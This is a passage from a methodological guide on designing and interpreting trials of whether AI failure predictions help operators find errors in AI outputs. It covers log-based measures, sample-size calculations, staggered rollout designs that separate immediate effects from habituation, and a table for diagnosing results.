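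Four kinds of log entry can supply most of the measures.

| Log entry | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator opens the invoice or other independent source | Checking rate | Opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read it |
| Operator corrects or rejects a wrong output | Errors found, wrong outputs accepted | The operator may have objected to something else |
| Operator changes or rejects a right output | Right outputs rejected | Some changes are a matter of style |
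| Time from opening the output to deciding | Time spent | A long pause may be thought or a coffee break |

Different measures of checking can give opposite results. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, compared people who had been told that the system could make errors with people who had not. The informed group spent an average of 121 seconds on the second level of information, against 234 seconds for the other group. But they clicked more there (33 times against 28) and spent longer on its detail pages (74 seconds against 48). The groups had only about 30 people each, and individuals varied widely, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A developer who looked only at time on the second level would conclude that being told about errors had made people careless. It is better to choose one definition of a check before the test, such as opening the invoice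 that the output came from.

### How many errors the test needs

A small test can easily miss a real effect. For example, Kıyak and colleagues' test of a ChatGPT warning could not rule out that the warning halved switching or doubled it. The precision of the result depends on how many errors operators have a chance to find, so the developer should plan the number of errors first and then the number of people.

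By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it exists. The number of errors needed in each arm is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors found in the two arms. In the running example, the reviewer finds 24% of errors without predictions and 41.6% with them, which gives 7.85 × 0.425 ÷ 0.031, or about 108 errors per arm.

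| Difference to detect | Errors needed per arm |
|---|---|
| All errors found, 24% to 41.6% | 108 |
| All errors found, 24% to 32.8% (half the gain) | 409 |
| Flagged errors found, 24% to 64% | 21 flagged |
| Unflagged errors found, 24% to 8% | 79 unflagged |
| Effect of a general warning, 24% to 28% | About 1,900 |

The 108 errors would include about 65 in flagged reports and 43 in unflagged ones. The 65 are more than enough to detect the gain on flagged errors, but the 43 give only slightly more than an even chance of detecting the fall from 24% to 8%. A developer could easily report a clear benefit and miss the harm. At 60% recall, the test needs about 198 errors per arm to include 79 unflagged ones.

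These figures treat every error as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, a careful operator finds several errors and a careless one misses several, so six errors seen by one person tell the developer less than six errors seen by six people. The usual correction is to multiply the number of errors by

1 + (errors per operator − 1) × correlation

With six errors per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 2, so the numbers double. The basic test then needs 216 errors and 36 operators per arm, or 144 in all. The version that can detect false reassurance needs 396 errors and 66 operators per arm, or 264 in all. Doubling is a cautious correction for the unflagged errors, because each operator sees only two or three of them.

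Giving each operator more work helps less than one might expect, because the multiplier rises to 3.2 with 12 errors per person. The larger test still needs 53 operators per arm. An organization that can't find that many could drop the general-warning arm, since even the larger test has far too few errors to detect a small benefit from such a warning.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims, which would raise the basic figure from 108 errors to 183. This stricter threshold makes sense for a published claim that failure predictions work in general. A company deciding whether to keep its own predictions can reasonably accept the usual p < 0.05, because it can reverse the decision.

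With four arms and several measures, one comparison may well look significant by chance, as possibly happened with the LSAT disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested. The developer should name the main comparisons before seeing any results. Two good choices are the share of all errors found with real versus sham predictions, and the share of unflagged errors found with real predictions versus no statement.

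### Running the test at work

A test on old outputs may last only an afternoon, when operators are new to the statements and know someone is watching. Habituation can develop over weeks, as it did in the app experiment by Vance and colleagues, so a test of failure predictions has to run for weeks during ordinary work.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour after repeated use. They propose trials in which some people have the assistance throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop at randomly assigned points.

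Suppose that in week eight, operators without predictions find 24% of errors. Operators who see predictions for the first time that week find 41.6%, and those who have seen them since week one find 22.4%. Then

immediate effect = 41.6 − 24 = +17.6 points

habituation effect = 22.4 − 41.6 = −19.2 points

total effect = 22.4 − 24 = −1.6 points

Researchers who compared only long-term users with non-users would find the total of −1.6 and might conclude that the predictions had never worked. The staggered start shows that they work at first and then lose their effect, so the developer should look for the cause before abandoning them. Wang and Baiocchi use "habituation" for any change that comes with repeated use, including greater trust in the algorithm. They recommend interviews to find out why the benefit fades.

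A study can also compare people who stop receiving predictions with people who never had them. If those who stopped receiving them find fewer errors, they may have lost the habit of looking for errors themselves.

The developer should assign each operator to a single arm, or each team if colleagues share tips about which entries tend to be wrong. The alternative is to show predictions on a random half of each operator's outputs, but Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results when earlier exposure affects later decisions. Operators may also assume that an output without a prediction is safe when the software has hidden the prediction for the test.

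Korom and colleagues' study included such a test. The company randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to see the AI tool's alerts. For the other half, the software generated and recorded the alerts without showing them, so the researchers could compare how often visits in each group ended with a serious alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Later it fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

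Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the visits. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool, with a 95% interval from 11% less common to 3% more common. In the next seven weeks, they were 13% less common, a clear difference. A one-month trial would not have shown this improvement. However, the company had also made the tool faster, coached the clinicians who used it, and shown them how they compared with colleagues, so the alerts alone may not explain the gain. The tool, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, also checked people's work, not an AI's output.

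Clinicians may have left some alerts unresolved because they had good reason to disagree, rather than because they ignored them. Resolving an alert also didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, since the reviewing doctors still found an error in about one case in five when the tool's final verdict on a diagnosis was "no concerns". Counting cleared alerts therefore can't replace an independent count of errors.

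The results apply only to the version of the AI system that operators used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial, and Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes it is fixed. After an update, the developer should measure precision and recall again, then repeat the behavioral test with at least the real-prediction and no-statement arms. If the new version makes half as many errors in every group of reports, the precision of the same flags falls from 30% to 15%, and operators may start to ignore them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that performance can also drift without an update, so some measurement must continue between tests.

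### Reading the results

The pattern across the measures shows which part of the process failed and what to change.

| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No change in doubt or checking | Operators don't notice or understand the statement | Move it next to the suspect entry and shorten it |
| Doubt up, checking flat | Operators don't know how to check, or the check takes too long | Name the check, link to the exact page, and allow time for it |
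| Checking up, detection flat | The flags are on correct outputs, or operators look at the error without seeing it | Improve precision in the first case and the check itself in the second |
| Flagged detection up, unflagged detection down | False reassurance | State what the system did not examine, and reserve some checks for unflagged outputs |
| Real and sham predictions work equally well | The statement prompts people to look, but its information adds nothing | Make the predictions more accurate, or replace them with something cheaper |
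| Fewer wrong outputs accepted, but more right ones rejected | Operators distrust everything with a flag | State how often the flags are right, and require a reason for each rejection |
| A gain that fades over several weeks | Habituation, false alarms or lack of time | Use the logs to find out which |

When operators check more but don't detect more errors, the share of errors they find in the reports they open shows why. If they still find 80%, they are checking well but opening the wrong reports. If the share has dropped, they are missing more of the errors in the reports they open.

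The second problem is common in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes "looking-but-not-seeing" errors, in which people follow wrong computer advice even though they have opened information that shows it is wrong. More checking is generally associated with fewer of these errors, but prompts to verify and training about overreliance have had little success, so another reminder is unlikely to help. The developer could instead show the scanned date and the AI's date side by side, or require operators to enter the scanned date first. If operators still miss the error after someone tells them where it is, the organization needs a different reviewer or a better source.

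When operators find more flagged errors and fewer unflagged ones, the developer has to weigh the gain against the loss. In the running example, operators find 24 more errors in flagged reports and 6.4 fewer in unflagged ones. The predictions are worth keeping if both kinds of error are about equally harmful. If the unflagged errors are on average about four times as harmful as the flagged ones, the gain disappears, and the developer should withdraw the predictions until they cover more of the errors that do the most harm or operators check more of the unflagged reports.
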